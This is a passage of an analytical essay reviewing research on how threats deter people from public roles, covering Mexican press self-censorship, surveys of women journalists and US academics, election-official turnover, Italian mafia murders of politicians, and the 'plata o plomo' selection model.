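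Salazar also asked whether newspapers resisted better when they had allies, such as human rights organisations. Critical headlines were more common in states with many such organisations. In the state with the most, her model predicts that 39 per cent of headlines would be critical with no attacks, and 6 per cent after sixteen attacks. In the state with the fewest, the prediction falls from 11 per cent to 5.8 per cent.

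Salazar interprets this as evidence that allies soften the effect of attacks until the violence becomes extreme, but her numbers support a weaker conclusion. Newspapers with many allies published more criticism at every level of attack, but their criticism also fell more as attacks increased, by a predicted 85 per cent in the state with the most rights organisations and 47 per cent in the state with the fewest. Allies may have helped a critical press to develop, or may simply have been active in the same places, but there is no sign that they made newspapers harder to deter. Salazar also tested whether a strong political opposition or a larger number of rival newspapers weakened the effect of attacks. Both estimates were smaller than their margins of error.

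All these results rest on only 74 combinations of state and year, so Salazar accepted weaker statistical evidence than researchers usually require. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since officials may attack journalists most where the press criticises them most. That would tend to hide deterrence, so the true effect of an attack could be larger than the estimate.

### The newest survey of women journalists

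Surveys can reach far more people than studies of newspaper archives, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded and who is chosen to answer them. In *Tipping point*, Posetti, Williams and colleagues (2026) analysed replies from 641 women in 119 countries for UN Women, in partnership with UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists. The respondents included journalists, human rights defenders, activists and writers. Among the journalists, 45 per cent said they censored themselves on social media and 22 per cent said they did so at work.

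The second figure is more relevant to the harm done to journalism, because self-censorship at work can remove whole subjects from coverage, while a reporter who stops posting opinions online may still write the same articles. An Indian environmental journalist told the researchers that local activists, stirred up by false accusations that she was a traitor, had confronted her relatives, and that she and her colleagues had then begun to withdraw from investigative reporting.

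Respondents ticked boxes under the statement "I have reacted in the following ways to the online violence I experience". This wording assumes that every respondent had experienced online violence, but UN Women Australia's *Seven in ten women human rights defenders, activists and journalists report online violence* reports that 30 per cent of the women surveyed had experienced none in the course of their work. A woman who had grown cautious after seeing a colleague abused could either tick the box for self-censorship or decide that the question did not apply to her. The result therefore mixes targets with an unknown number of bystanders. If only targets ticked the box, the overall rate of self-censorship on social media, 41 per cent, would mean a rate of nearly 60 per cent among targets. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as self-censorship, which could be anything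 from deleting a joke to abandoning an investigation.

The survey has no response rate, because nobody knows how many people received it. UN Women, UNESCO, the International Center for Journalists and their partners sent it through trusted networks, including groups concerned with journalists' safety, and recipients passed it on. Women with experience of abuse were probably more likely to see it and to finish it. Of 1,588 valid responses, the researchers used only the 874 from people, including men, who answered all the key questions. They say the results are not generalisable.

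The lack of random sampling also weakens Posetti and colleagues' most striking finding, that self-censorship on social media among women journalists rose from 30 per cent in 2020 to 45 per cent in 2025. They report a statistical test showing that the difference is too large to be due to chance, but the test can rule out chance only between random samples. If the later survey reached a larger share of women who had suffered abuse, the figure would have risen even if nobody had changed her behaviour. The increase may well be real, but following the same women from one survey to the next would show it much better.

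### Fear of attackers and fear of funders

Researchers measuring self-censorship can easily confuse fear of a personal attack with other reasons for avoiding a subject, as a survey of American academics shows. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* reports on 4,003 people surveyed between September and November 2025. In the 21 states with laws restricting how academics may teach topics such as race and gender, 29 per cent agreed that in the past five years they had avoided pursuing certain topics in their research "due to changes in state law or policy". Among all respondents, 20 per cent agreed.

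This wording is clearer than a question about "self-censorship" because it specifies an action, a period and a cause. But the cause is the law, so the question does not cover threats or smears from strangers, and some respondents may simply have been trying to comply with the rules. Scientists may also drop a project because they lost the grant for it, which is not self-censorship. In 2003 no researcher on the list lost funding, but 8 per cent of Ithaka S+R's respondents had lost a federal grant in 2025 alone.

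The response rate was only 2.98 per cent, from a list of 225,663 email addresses. If academics who had avoided topics were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true figure in the restrictive states would be 17 per cent instead of 29. The result is still more credible than the response rate suggests. The questions about academic freedom were part of a broader survey of research practices, so people had other reasons to answer. The pattern across subjects also makes sense. Researchers in education and nursing were more likely than social scientists to have avoided topics, and mathematicians, whose work rarely touches on race or gender, were much less likely.

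In Mexico, Salazar could partly separate the effect of advertising money from that of violence. State governments that devoted more of their spending to advertising contracts received less criticism, as one would expect if newspapers feared losing the income. Attacks were still associated with fewer critical headlines after she accounted for this spending.

Kempner's survey does not allow the same separation. Most of the researchers believed that the lobbyists had compiled their list by searching the NIH database for keywords, so they had a reason to hide those words from the lobbyists. But 55 per cent also thought that the political climate had made the NIH less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, which was a reason to hide the words from the NIH too. Comparing the applications with the articles that followed would help show which fear mattered more. Researchers worried only about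 funding could put "sex workers" back once they had the grant, but those worried about the lobbyists would have to keep the words out of the article as well.

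## Do threats drive officials out of their jobs?

Some of the scientists in Kempner's survey changed careers instead of changing their wording. Departures are easier to count than missing words, because researchers can check whether an office has the same person in charge as it had four years ago, but it is harder to find out why someone left.

American election officials are the best test case because threats against them rose sharply after the 2020 presidential election, which Donald Trump falsely claimed to have won. Researchers can therefore compare departures before and after the election. Staff at abortion clinics have also resigned under threat, but clinics have faced violence for decades, so there is no calm period for comparison.

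### How many more officials left

Ferrer, Thompson and Orey (2024), in *Election Official Turnover Rates from 2000–2024*, traced 18,644 chief local election officials in 6,290 jurisdictions for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group. They counted turnover when a jurisdiction's chief election official was not the same person as four years earlier, so a county that went through three directors in that time counts once. Turnover was about 28 per cent in 2004, 34 per cent in 2020 and 39 per cent in 2022. Shorman (2025), in *Turnover among election officials reaches new high, report finds*, reports that an updated study put it at 40.9 per cent in 2024, the highest in at least 25 years.

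The two studies left opposite impressions of the 2020 election's effect. The press release for the first, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *New Data Provides Insights into Twenty Years of Election Official Turnover* (2024), described a steady rise over two decades with "only a slight uptick after the 2020 election". Parks (2025) reported in *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades* that the second study, an update of the first, showed that 2020 had amplified the trend. Orey, who worked on both studies, told Parks that the result was consistent with the burnout and threats officials faced.

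The numbers changed less than the wording. To separate the recent increase from the older one, Ferrer and colleagues fitted a straight line to the turnover rates from 2004 to 2020 and extended it. Those rates averaged 31 per cent and rose by 1.6 percentage points every four years. If the average falls in the middle of the period, in 2012, the line gives:

expected turnover in 2022 = 31 + (1.6 × 2.5) = 35 per cent

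expected turnover in 2024 = 31 + (1.6 × 3) = 35.8 per cent

Turnover was therefore about 4 points above the trend in 2022 and 5 points above it in 2024. The two figures overlap, since an official who left in 2021 counts in both. Turnover was also 2.6 points above its earlier trend in 2016, so a gap more than half as large as either of these can occur without a disputed election.

On these figures, about one in ten departures between 2018 and 2022 was above the trend, and one in eight between 2020 and 2024. Threats may have caused fewer departures than that, because the pandemic also began in 2020, or more, if turnover would otherwise have levelled off.

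The evidence for a sharp break from past turnover is stronger in jurisdictions with at least 100,000 residents of voting age. These make up only 7 per cent of the total and barely affect the national rate, because it gives a Wisconsin village the same weight as Los Angeles County. Their turnover averaged about 35 per cent between 2004 and 2020, with no significant rise, then reached 46 per cent in 2022. Nearly a quarter of the 2022 departures were beyond the number expected at the earlier average. Shorman measures the increase from 31 per cent in 2018, a low starting point that makes it look bigger. Turnover in large jurisdictions was still about 46 per cent in 2024, so the further national rise that year came from smaller ones.

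*Turning the Tide on Turnover*, by the political reform group Issue One, reports that half of the counties in 11 western states lost at least one chief election official between November 2020 and November 2025. That is higher than the national rate of 40.9 per cent, but it covers five years instead of four. If officials left at a steady pace, the national rate would be 48 per cent over five years, so turnover in the West appears close to the national level. At the national pace of 2016 to 2020, the five-year figure would have been about 40 per cent. Issue One's count starts in November 2020, so it can't show how much turnover is normal in the West.

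### Were threats the reason?

If threats drive people out, turnover should have risen most where threats were most common, and to some extent it did. In a 2022 survey that Ferrer and colleagues cite, 67 per cent of officials in jurisdictions with more than 250,000 residents reported harassment, compared with 20 per cent in those with fewer than 25,000. Turnover rose from 33 per cent in 2018 to 40 per cent in 2022 in states that the 2020 candidates contested closely, and from 32 to 37 per cent elsewhere. Ferrer and colleagues accept that chance or the larger size of jurisdictions in the contested states might explain the two-point difference between these increases.

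Issue One found a much wider gap. Turnover occurred in 80 per cent of western counties where the 2020 margin was 5 per cent or less, but in only 40 per cent of those where it was more than 50 per cent. County size is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the rate was 60 per cent in the most populous counties and 45 per cent in the smallest. Part of the gap may come from how Issue One counted turnover. Arizona, one of the region's two battleground states, usually splits the job between two officials, and Issue One counted the departure of either as turnover. If each post had an even chance of changing hands, 75 per cent of counties with two posts would show turnover, compared with 50 per cent of counties with one.

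In a more direct test, Ferrer and colleagues also matched their turnover records to a 2023 survey that asked officials whether anyone had harassed or threatened them, and whether they knew of someone who had retired because of such treatment. Turnover was similar in places with more and less harassment. This is the best evidence against the popular explanation, but the test could easily have missed a real effect because only people in office in 2023 could answer the survey. If threats had driven out an official in 2021 and her successor had not yet been threatened, the office would have counted as having high turnover and little harassment.

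Issue One classes about 76 per cent of officials' departures in western states as voluntary, and attributes 13 per cent to term limits and 5 per cent to lost elections. Voluntary departures include ordinary retirements, so the 76 per cent figure doesn't show how many officials left out of fear. A simple count of departures also treats officials who moved to other public jobs as losses. Michelle Forney left Pinal County, Arizona, for a job with Nevada's secretary of state. Bob Bartelsmeyer left Cochise County after election sceptics ridiculed and intimidated him, but went back to running elections in the county he had come from.

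Individual accounts reveal more about why officials leave. Leslie Hoffman, who left her post as recorder of Yavapai County, Arizona, in 2022, said that threats and harassment had contributed to her decision. Lisa Marra resigned in Cochise County, calling her working environment physically and emotionally threatening. She had been in a stand-off with the county's own supervisors, who had illegally asked her to release ballots for a hand count, so protection from angry strangers would not have solved her problem.

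The reasons officials give for leaving can also conceal fear. Cathy Darling Allen retired from her post in Shasta County, California, after a diagnosis of heart failure, writing that she needed to reduce stress. She told CyberScoop (2024) that worrying every day about her own safety and that of her staff and voters "takes a toll". Her illness and her fear were both real, and a count of departures can't be used to tell whether either alone would have made her leave.

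### What the surveys add

In early 2026, 32 per cent of respondents to the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job, and 23 per cent were concerned about being assaulted at home or at work. Fewer than one in ten of the officials invited replied. The definition of abuse included demeaning comments, so the 32 per cent figure doesn't show how many had faced threats of violence. The survey also covered only officials still in their jobs, so it understates the problem if those who suffered most have quit.

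The Elections & Voting Information Center (EVIC), an academic research centre, asked officials more directly about leaving in its 2024 survey. Fourteen per cent had considered leaving over safety in the past year, and nearly half knew of someone who had left partly out of fear, according to Portland State University's *How Are The Stewards of Democracy Doing*. Hundreds of officials may know of the same resignation, so the second figure doesn't measure how many left. It does show that news of these departures spreads, which indirect deterrence requires. None of the turnover studies separates officials who left after being targeted from those who left after hearing about colleagues who were.

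EVIC's *Declining Job Satisfaction Among Local Election Administrators* finds that harassment and workload are each associated with lower job satisfaction. Its model predicts that officials who were not harassed but had the largest increase in workload are more likely to be very satisfied than officials who were harassed but had no increase in workload. Yet the most lasting fall in satisfaction was in jurisdictions with 5,000 or fewer registered voters, where harassment is less common. In the largest jurisdictions, satisfaction fell by nearly 20 points between 2020 and 2022 but had recovered by 2024. Turnover there was very high, so satisfaction may have recovered partly because the unhappiest officials had left.

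*From Scarcity to Safety*, a University of Missouri–St. Louis study in Electionline Weekly, reports that fears for safety made officials more inclined to leave, while adequate resources made them less so. More than half of the estimated effect of these conditions came through job satisfaction. Harassment may therefore lower the personal benefit of doing the job, b, by making the work less satisfying, as well as raising the perceived chance of attack, p. An official who quits only because the work has become less satisfying isn't deterred in the strict sense, since she isn't trying to avoid another attack, but the office still loses her.

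The same team found that safety concerns reduced job satisfaction most among officials who felt most capable and most committed to public service, the people one might expect to be least likely to leave. But the study measured intentions at a single time, and some people who think about leaving never do.

### Age, pay and workload

Ageing probably explains part of the long-term rise in turnover. Officials aged 50 or over made up about 63 per cent of the workforce in the mid-2000s and 74 per cent in 2020. Ferrer and colleagues found that 62 per cent of those aged 65 or over had left since 2020, compared with 36 per cent of those aged 50 to 65. On the generous assumption that the extra 11 per cent of the workforce were all over 65 and had replaced people who left at the lower rate, turnover would rise by 11 per cent of 26 points, or about 3 points. That is half of the increase between 2004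 and 2020. Gradual ageing can't easily explain the 11-point jump in turnover in large jurisdictions around 2020.

Age and threats may also combine to make officials leave. An official who can already draw a pension loses little by leaving, so harassment may persuade her to retire, say, two years early. If so, turnover should later dip below its usual level, because some expected retirements have already happened. There is no sign of a dip yet. According to Votebeat (2026), 53 chief officials left in the western states in 2025, almost as many as the 55 who left in the year after the 2020 election.

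A typical local election official earns about $50,000 a year, according to the Brennan Center, and Michigan Public (2024) lists chronically low pay and resources among the causes of turnover. But pay was low before 2020 too, so it can explain a sudden rise in turnover only if other jobs became more attractive. Low pay may matter more because it gives officials less reason to put up with threats.

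Workload is the rival explanation that researchers have tested most directly. *The Effect of Workload on Public Official Retention*, by Ferrer, compared turnover with the number of election days each jurisdiction ran between 2014 and 2020 and found no statistically significant relationship. These nationwide data end before the main rise in turnover, but Ferrer also found no relationship in hand-collected data for the 400 most populous counties, which run to 2024. This makes it less likely that extra elections drive people out, but the number of election days doesn't capture other work, such as new security procedures and frequent changes in the law. Some of the extra work may itself be harassment, as when people who believe an election was stolen flood an office with requests for records.

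A better test would compare election officials with county treasurers or assessors of similar age and pay who don't run elections. Both groups lived through the pandemic and could find other work when employers were hiring. If turnover rose only among election officials, the change was probably related to elections, though researchers would still have to separate threats from workload. Until someone makes that comparison, the evidence supports concluding only that threats drove out some officials, probably contributed to the jump in large jurisdictions, and don't account for most departures nationally.

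### Health officials in the pandemic

Public health officials took on a similar risk in 2020, when they began to close businesses and require masks under their own names. Ward and colleagues (*Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials*, 2022) combined news reports with a national survey of local health departments covering March 2020 to January 2021. Of the departments that responded, 57 per cent reported harassment. They also identified 222 departures by health officials nationwide, 36 per cent of them accompanied by reports of harassment.

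The 36 per cent figure is not the share of departures that harassment caused, because some harassed officials would have left anyway for other reasons. With harassment in more than half of departments, one might expect it to accompany more than 36 per cent of departures by coincidence alone. However, the two percentages come from different kinds of record, and the 36 per cent figure may leave out harassment that never reached the news.

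Leider and colleagues (2023), in *The Exodus of State and Local Public Health Employees*, found that nearly half of state and local public health employees left between 2017 and 2021, and that departures began rising before COVID-19. Most of these employees did not hold posts that exposed them to attack. As with election officials, the attacks came when employees were already leaving for other reasons, and the pandemic exhausted staff while they were also facing threats.

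### What leaves with them

The share of chief election officials with at least six years in their role fell from 60 per cent in 2006 to 47 per cent in 2024. The effect on voters depends partly on who replaces those who leave, and many newcomers have already worked in elections. News reports often count only the years of experience lost. Spotlight PA (2024) reported that in four months Pennsylvania had lost three directors with roughly 45 years of combined experience. That total doesn't account for their replacements' experience, and would be the same if each director had been succeeded by a deputy who had worked with her for a decade.

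Pennsylvania also provides the clearest examples of mistakes. In November 2023, 12 counties reported 16 errors, more than double the number in any other election since 2019, according to Votebeat (2023). Greene County's mail ballots had instructions to vote for up to three county commissioners when the limit was two, which could have invalidated the votes of anyone who followed them. The public broadcaster WHYY reported that four of the five counties with the most errors since 2019 were also among those with the highest turnover.

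Inexperience is a plausible cause, and state officials blamed it, but errors can also cause turnover. In Arizona, Pinal County parted with its elections director days after a programming error led to misprinted ballots. Counties under closer scrutiny may also report more of the mistakes they make. Five counties are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

Ferrer and colleagues found no discernible fall in voter participation nationally where the chief official had changed. This is reassuring about whether people could vote, but participation doesn't capture every problem, since everyone misled by Greene County's instruction would still have counted as taking part.

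Comparing experienced staff with beginners can also mislead, because they may do different work. Hostetter and Atkeson (2026) found that experienced poll workers reported more conflicts with voters and observers, and more trouble with voting machines. They suggest this may be because experienced workers have more duties. Researchers who counted only problems per worker could conclude that experience makes people worse at the job.

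The strongest evidence that turnover harms a public service comes from Brazilian schools. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* compares municipalities where a new party narrowly won office with those where it narrowly lost. Chance plays a large part in close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Where a new party won, municipal schools replaced more of their staff and test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, a small loss. Scores did not fall in local schools outside the municipality's control, so a general disruption to the town is an unlikely explanation. Officials leaving out of fear may cause more or less damage than a new party replacing staff, and nobody has run an equivalent test on election offices.

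New officials may be harder to drive out. Orey told the magazine Governing that they know what they are getting into, whereas someone who took the job years before 2020 might never have agreed to work under such pressure.

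## Do fewer or less able people come forward?

When threats drive officials out, other people must be willing to replace them. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, demanded the resignation of 463 mayors, backed by threats of kidnapping and assassination. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) reports that two months later two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. Colombia then needed 222 replacements, and anyone considering one of the jobs knew that the previous mayor had resigned under threat.

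Dal Bó and colleagues explain why the people who come forward may be less able when individuals are under attack. Research on murders of Italian politicians fits their theory, although the mafias may be changing who wins elections rather than who stands. In Mexico, places where killers have targeted journalists now have fewer journalists, and they are younger.

### Silver or lead

Drug cartels gave Colombian judges and officials a choice between a bribe and a bullet, known as "plata o plomo?" ("silver or lead?"). Dal Bó and colleagues turned this into a two-stage model. People first choose between public office, which pays a fixed salary, and private work, which pays according to ability. Those who take office then face a pressure group that wants something only they can grant. The group offers a bribe for agreeing and threatens punishment for refusing, which can be violence, a lawsuit or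 a smear campaign.

Let w be the salary, s the bribe, t the harm that the punishment would do, and c the cost to the official of a corrupt deal, which includes guilt and the risk of getting caught. An official who refuses ends up with w − t, and one who agrees ends up with w + s − c. The group wants agreement as cheaply as possible, so it offers the smallest bribe that makes agreeing no worse than refusing:

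s = c − t

An official who takes this bribe ends up with:

w + (c − t) − c = w − t

The job is therefore worth w − t whether or not the official gives in. If the group could only offer bribes, t would be zero and the job would be worth exactly its salary, because the bribe would only offset what the official loses by accepting it. A threat makes the job worse for honest and corrupt people alike. It also lets the group pay smaller bribes, so groups that could not afford to corrupt an official with bribes alone can now do so.

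Suppose a mayor earns €60,000, and the guilt and risk of a corrupt deal would be as bad for the mayor as losing €20,000. Three people are interested in the job: Anna, a shop manager who earns €35,000; Bruno, an accountant who earns €50,000; and Carla, an engineer who earns €58,000. Under the model's assumptions, private pay reflects ability and the most able candidate gets the job.

| Harm threatened | Bribe offered | What the job is worth | Who stands | Who becomes mayor |
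|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €20,000 | €60,000 | Anna, Bruno and Carla | Carla |
| €5,000 | €15,000 | €55,000 | Anna and Bruno | Bruno |
| €15,000 | €5,000 | €45,000 | Anna | Anna |

Carla drops out first because she has the least to gain, which is b in the bystander's rule, p × L > b. Without threats, being mayor would pay her only €2,000 more than engineering, while Bruno would gain €10,000 and Anna €25,000. The town has a mayor in every case, so a count of vacant posts would show no harm.

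In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, cheaper attacks lead to worse officials, whether the attacks involve influencing the media, manipulating the courts or hiring thugs. This happens because groups that already threaten officials do so more severely, and groups that previously left officials alone start making threats. Officials who control more public money also attract more pressure, which can make a powerful job less appealing than a minor one.

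The town could win Carla back despite the €5,000 threat by raising the salary to €65,000. Dal Bó and colleagues warn that the public might have to pay very large salaries to make up for threats of violence. Higher pay may also provoke more violence. Pulejo and Querubín (2023), in *Plata y Plomo*, found that better-paid politicians did more to prevent corruption in public contracts and suffered more violence from criminals. The extra pay changed how politicians behaved in office but did not attract better ones.

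The prediction about ability depends on the assumption that private pay reflects ability. A well-paid engineer could make a worse mayor than a shop manager. The model also leaves out non-financial reasons for wanting office. If Carla cared enough about her town to serve for half the salary, she might be the last of the three to withdraw. The model also assumes that only people in public office receive threats, which Dal Bó and colleagues describe as a simplification. Where criminals also extort money from engineers, Carla gains less safety by staying out of politics.

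### Murders of Italian politicians

*Strike One to Educate One Hundred* (Daniele, 2015) tested the theory using murders of local politicians by Italian criminal organisations. A parliamentary inquiry counted 132 murders of local politicians between 1975 and 2011 and linked 97 of them to organised crime. Records of politicians' schooling begin in 1985, so Daniele could study only 43 murders. He looked at about 1,350 municipalities in Sicily, Calabria and Campania, the southern regions where most of the murders happened.

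Daniele measured ability by years of schooling, counting 13 for a secondary school diploma and 18 for a degree. For each election, he averaged the schooling of politicians who had won office for the first time. He then compared how this average changed after a murder with how it changed over the same years in municipalities without one. He focused on newcomers because they had not yet entered politics at the time of the murder, so they were unlikely to have been involved in whatever led to it.

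In the ten years after a murder, newcomers had 1.2 to 1.5 years less schooling than expected from the comparison, against an average of about 13 years. This is equivalent to one in four newcomers having only a secondary school diploma instead of a degree. The effect was stronger at the first election after the murder but persisted at the second.

Newcomers' schooling had not been declining before the murders, which makes it more likely that the murders caused the fall. But only about 65 of the nearly 7,000 elections in the data took place in a municipality where there had been a murder in the previous ten years. When Daniele compared only municipalities where there was a murder at some point, he estimated a larger fall, of 1.9 years, but with so few cases the estimate was not statistically significant.

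Among all elected politicians, schooling fell by about half a year. This was a smaller drop than among new members, as expected when only 14 per cent of the winners in an average election were newcomers. Daniele did not test whether less educated politicians ran their towns any worse.

The effect spread to neighbouring municipalities, where newcomers had about five or six months less schooling after the murder. This is better evidence of indirect deterrence than the fall in the victim's own town, where a local cause could explain both the murder and the change in newcomers. Potential candidates in the next town were bystanders, and nothing that had happened on their own council could have caused the murder. The estimate is less certain, however, because it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and researchers usually require 5 per cent. *Strike one to educate one hundred*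 (Daniele, 2019), the version later published in a journal, also reports that the effect reached nearby municipalities.

If the estimate for neighbouring towns is right, most of the harm happened in towns where there had been no murder. The effect there was about a third as large, but the data include 834 elections held after a murder in a neighbouring town, almost 13 times the number held after a murder in the same town. If each election brought in a similar number of newcomers, the total loss of schooling among them was about four times as large in the neighbouring towns as in the towns where the murders took place.

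### Who stands or who wins?

Daniele's records show who won each election but not who stood. Fewer educated people may have put themselves forward, as the model predicts, or they may have stood as before and lost. Daniele found no sign that murders had affected which party won, and his estimate of the fall in schooling barely changed when he accounted for the winning party. These results count against the idea that voters turned to extreme parties with less educated candidates. But criminals could have told voters which candidates to support within a party, and his test would not have detected that.

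In *Self-selecting candidates or compelling voters* (2022), Baraldi, Immordino and Stimolo studied candidates for mayor as well as winners. They used a 1991 law that lets Italy's national government dissolve a council it suspects of mafia infiltration, after which commissioners run the municipality for one or two years before a new election. They found that organised crime did not stop highly qualified people from running for mayor, but led citizens to vote for less qualified ones. Baraldi studied the same law again in *Mafia and Political Competition Redirecting Votes not Discouraging Candidates* (2025) and found that elections became much more competitive immediately after a dissolution. She again concluded that mafias work mainly through voters.

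These findings weaken earlier evidence for the selection model. Daniele and Geys (2015), in *Organized crime, institutions and political quality*, found that politicians' average schooling rose after the government dissolved a council over mafia links. The increase was largest among mayors and the aldermen they appoint, who have the most direct power over policy. Schooling did not rise when a council was dissolved for other reasons. Daniele and Geys took this to support the model because weakening the mafia should make office safer and attract abler people. But voters may also have become free to choose educated candidates who had been standing all along.

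Both explanations could be right, because Baraldi and colleagues studied different people under a different kind of pressure. Mayoral candidates have probably already committed to politics, whereas many of the potential newcomers in Daniele's study were still deciding whether to enter. A mafia that has infiltrated a council can also get its way quietly, by delivering votes to its friends, whereas after a murder everyone in the area knows that holding office can be fatal.

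The effect on neighbouring towns does not settle the question, since the same criminal group may control votes in several of them. The timing of attacks gives the selection model some support. Daniele's *Mafia, elections and violence against politicians* found that in parts of Italy where organised crime is strong, attacks on local politicians become more likely in the weeks right after an election, especially if the local government has changed. The attackers seem to put pressure on whoever has won, as they do in the model. But the Sicilian Mafia has also killed more people involved in politics in the year before elections, which fits an attempt to influence the result.

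A better test would compare the schooling of everyone who stood for a council before and after a murder, in the same town and in neighbouring ones. If educated people kept standing but lost more often, the murder must have changed how people voted. If fewer of them stood, fear would be the likelier explanation, though researchers would still have to check whether party leaders had stopped selecting them.

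### Who becomes a journalist in Mexico

Voters do not choose journalists, so voters' choices cannot explain a change in who does the job. Jurado and Morales studied the killings of 45 Mexican journalists between 2010 and 2020 in *How violence against journalists reshapes the profession* (2026). They tracked the victims' news outlets over the next few months and the profession over several years.

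Jurado and Morales measured the immediate effect by comparing the number of Twitter posts by the victims' outlets with the number by outlets that had not yet had a journalist killed. In the ten months after a killing, the affected outlets' posts fell by an average of 0.38 log points, or about 240 posts a month from an average of roughly 850. The effect tended to fade after 10 to 20 months.

Disruption probably explains more of this fall than fear does. Posts fell on every subject, whereas frightened editors would presumably have cut crime and corruption first. Grammatical errors also became more common, as one would expect in a short-staffed, grieving newsroom. The comparison provides little evidence about bystanders at other outlets, because Jurado and Morales used those outlets as the benchmark. If journalists there had also grown cautious and posted less, the measured fall would understate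 the full effect of the killing.

In parts of Mexico where more journalists had died, the share of people working as journalists fell markedly compared with similar occupations, according to the 2010 and 2015 censuses. Those who still did the job were younger and less likely to be married or have children. Because similar occupations faced the same general violence, the comparison makes it more likely that danger specific to journalism caused the change.

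Jurado and Morales did not test why the number of posts recovered, but it could recover even if the profession did not. For example, after one reporter in a newsroom of ten is murdered, two colleagues with children might resign, leaving seven who cannot keep up. If the editor hires three recent graduates within a year, the outlet could post as often as before. But three beginners would have replaced three experienced reporters, and a count of posts would not show this.

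Career choices are also harder to reverse than a cut in output. A reporter who has retrained as a teacher may not return when the local outlet resumes normal posting, and a student who chose law over journalism has already spent years studying it. People choosing a career also have to consider the danger over decades, and each new killing reminds them of it. But the censuses are only five years apart, so they cannot show how long the changes last.

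The shift towards younger journalists suggests that violence drove experienced people out. If it had only discouraged beginners, the average age would have risen. The censuses do not count people who gave up the idea of journalism before they started, so how much violence reduced recruitment remains uncertain.

The change in family circumstances suggests a different kind of selection from that in Dal Bó and colleagues' model. In that model, everyone suffers equally from a given threat, and people with the best alternatives leave first. In Mexico, those with the most to lose may have left first. A parent has a larger L than a single colleague facing the same danger, even if neither could earn more elsewhere. This selection need not make a profession less able, since a young single reporter may be very good. Jurado and Morales raise the possibility that journalism has become less professional,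 but the censuses do not measure the quality of reporting.

The public seems to have been worse off after the killings. Jurado and Morales found that killings were associated with lower scores for municipal transparency, which depend on how completely local governments publish their budgets. The PRI, a party with a historical reputation for corruption, also gained a modest electoral advantage. Officials who expect less scrutiny may disclose less, but these results do not show whether the cause was the temporary drop in coverage or the lasting change in who did the reporting.

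### Threats short of murder

We cannot tell from the Italian and Mexican studies of murder how many people would stay out of public life because of abusive messages, lawsuits or smears. A mild threat may be enough to deter a candidate who has little to gain from a post, as with the software reviewer who gains little by refusing bad code. In the example, any threat that Carla would pay more than €2,000 to avoid would keep her out. But people who consider unpaid posts presumably value the work itself, so they could be harder to deter than their lack of pay suggests.

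Dal Bó and colleagues quote Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that a member of parliament who thwarted powerful monopolists could expect "the most infamous abuse and detraction". They also point out that such smears can backfire. If voters know that a pressure group is behind an accusation, they may infer that the target is honest, since the group would have no reason to attack an official who had given in. A smear remains effective when genuine accusations are also common and nobody knows where a particular one came from.

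Dal Bó and colleagues support this part of their argument with individual cases, which show how hard it is to distinguish people who are reluctant to run from people who decide not to. In 2001 the British politician Michael Portillo hesitated to run for the leadership of the Conservative Party because he feared an anti-gay smear campaign, but he ran anyway and lost. A survey taken while he was hesitating would have recorded him as less willing to run, even though he later did. People who would never have run can also report in a survey that abuse puts them off, and their answers don't measure how many candidates a party has lost.

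A second case offers stronger evidence of a shortage than a statement of reluctance, because seats were actually empty. In 2002 Argentina's central bank had two vacancies on its board, and banks could easily take legal action against the people who regulated them. The central bank's president, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity, partly because he was struggling to attract distinguished professionals to the board. Congress refused, and he resigned. But the country's economy had just collapsed and its banks were in severe crisis, so a qualified economist could have turned down the job for those reasons alone.

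To separate these reasons, researchers would need to know who considered a post and then declined it. Official lists of candidates leave out people like Carla, who withdraw before filing papers. Parties and appointment committees often know whom they approached, so their records would be a better place to start. Researchers could compare refusals before and after a well-publicised smear with refusals over the same period for similar posts elsewhere. They would also need to compare the qualifications of those who accepted, because a party that loses its first choice will usually find another candidate.

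## Who does the exposed work once people avoid it?

Officials who fear attack can pass their most dangerous decisions to someone less exposed instead of resigning. This would not show up in a count of departures or a study of new recruits, because the same person still holds the post. It is a form of displacement, since the work still gets done, but the person now doing it may be less skilled, or may be someone outsiders cannot identify or challenge.

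### Ways of handing over a decision

Suppose the software reviewer no longer wants her name on refusals. She could ask a newcomer to the project to make them, which protects her if angry contributors blame whoever signed the refusal. But the newcomer will miss faults she would have caught, and may have fewer friends to defend him. Work can also pass to juniors without anyone planning it, as may have happened in the parts of Mexico where killings left the press younger.

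The foundation behind the project could instead pay an outside firm to review the code. Companies in trouble do something similar when they hire a temporary chief executive to make unpopular decisions. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes an advertisement by the McShane Group, a supplier of such executives, which promises that the permanent successor will start "untainted by any residual negative feelings". A contractor has less to fear when people get angry, because it can leave. It also has less reason to care whether the software still works in five years, and it may avoid any decision that would lose it the next contract. When users complain, the foundation and the firm may blame each other.

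A committee of five could issue refusals under its collective name. If an attacker picks one member at random, each faces a fifth of the risk. But each may also get only a fifth of the personal benefit of a good decision, in which case the risk still outweighs the benefit whenever it would for a single reviewer. If the attacker has time to smear all five, each member faces the full risk for a fifth of the benefit, and the committee will be more timid than a single reviewer. A committee protects its members better if they value good software more than credit for it. The drawback is that no single person has to defend the decision, and a contributor who suspects one member of a grudge can't tell whether that member swayed the vote.

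Anonymity lets the experienced reviewer keep doing the work herself, just as *Reforma* could print dangerous stories without a byline. But people who want to challenge her decisions can't check her qualifications or find out whether she works for a competitor. Anonymity also protects careless reviewers.

Finally, the project could let a program accept or refuse code. A program can't be frightened, but an attacker can instead threaten the person who chose it and can switch it off. The program may also judge unusual contributions poorly, and a contributor who thinks it has made a mistake may find nobody willing to reconsider.

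### Whom do people blame?

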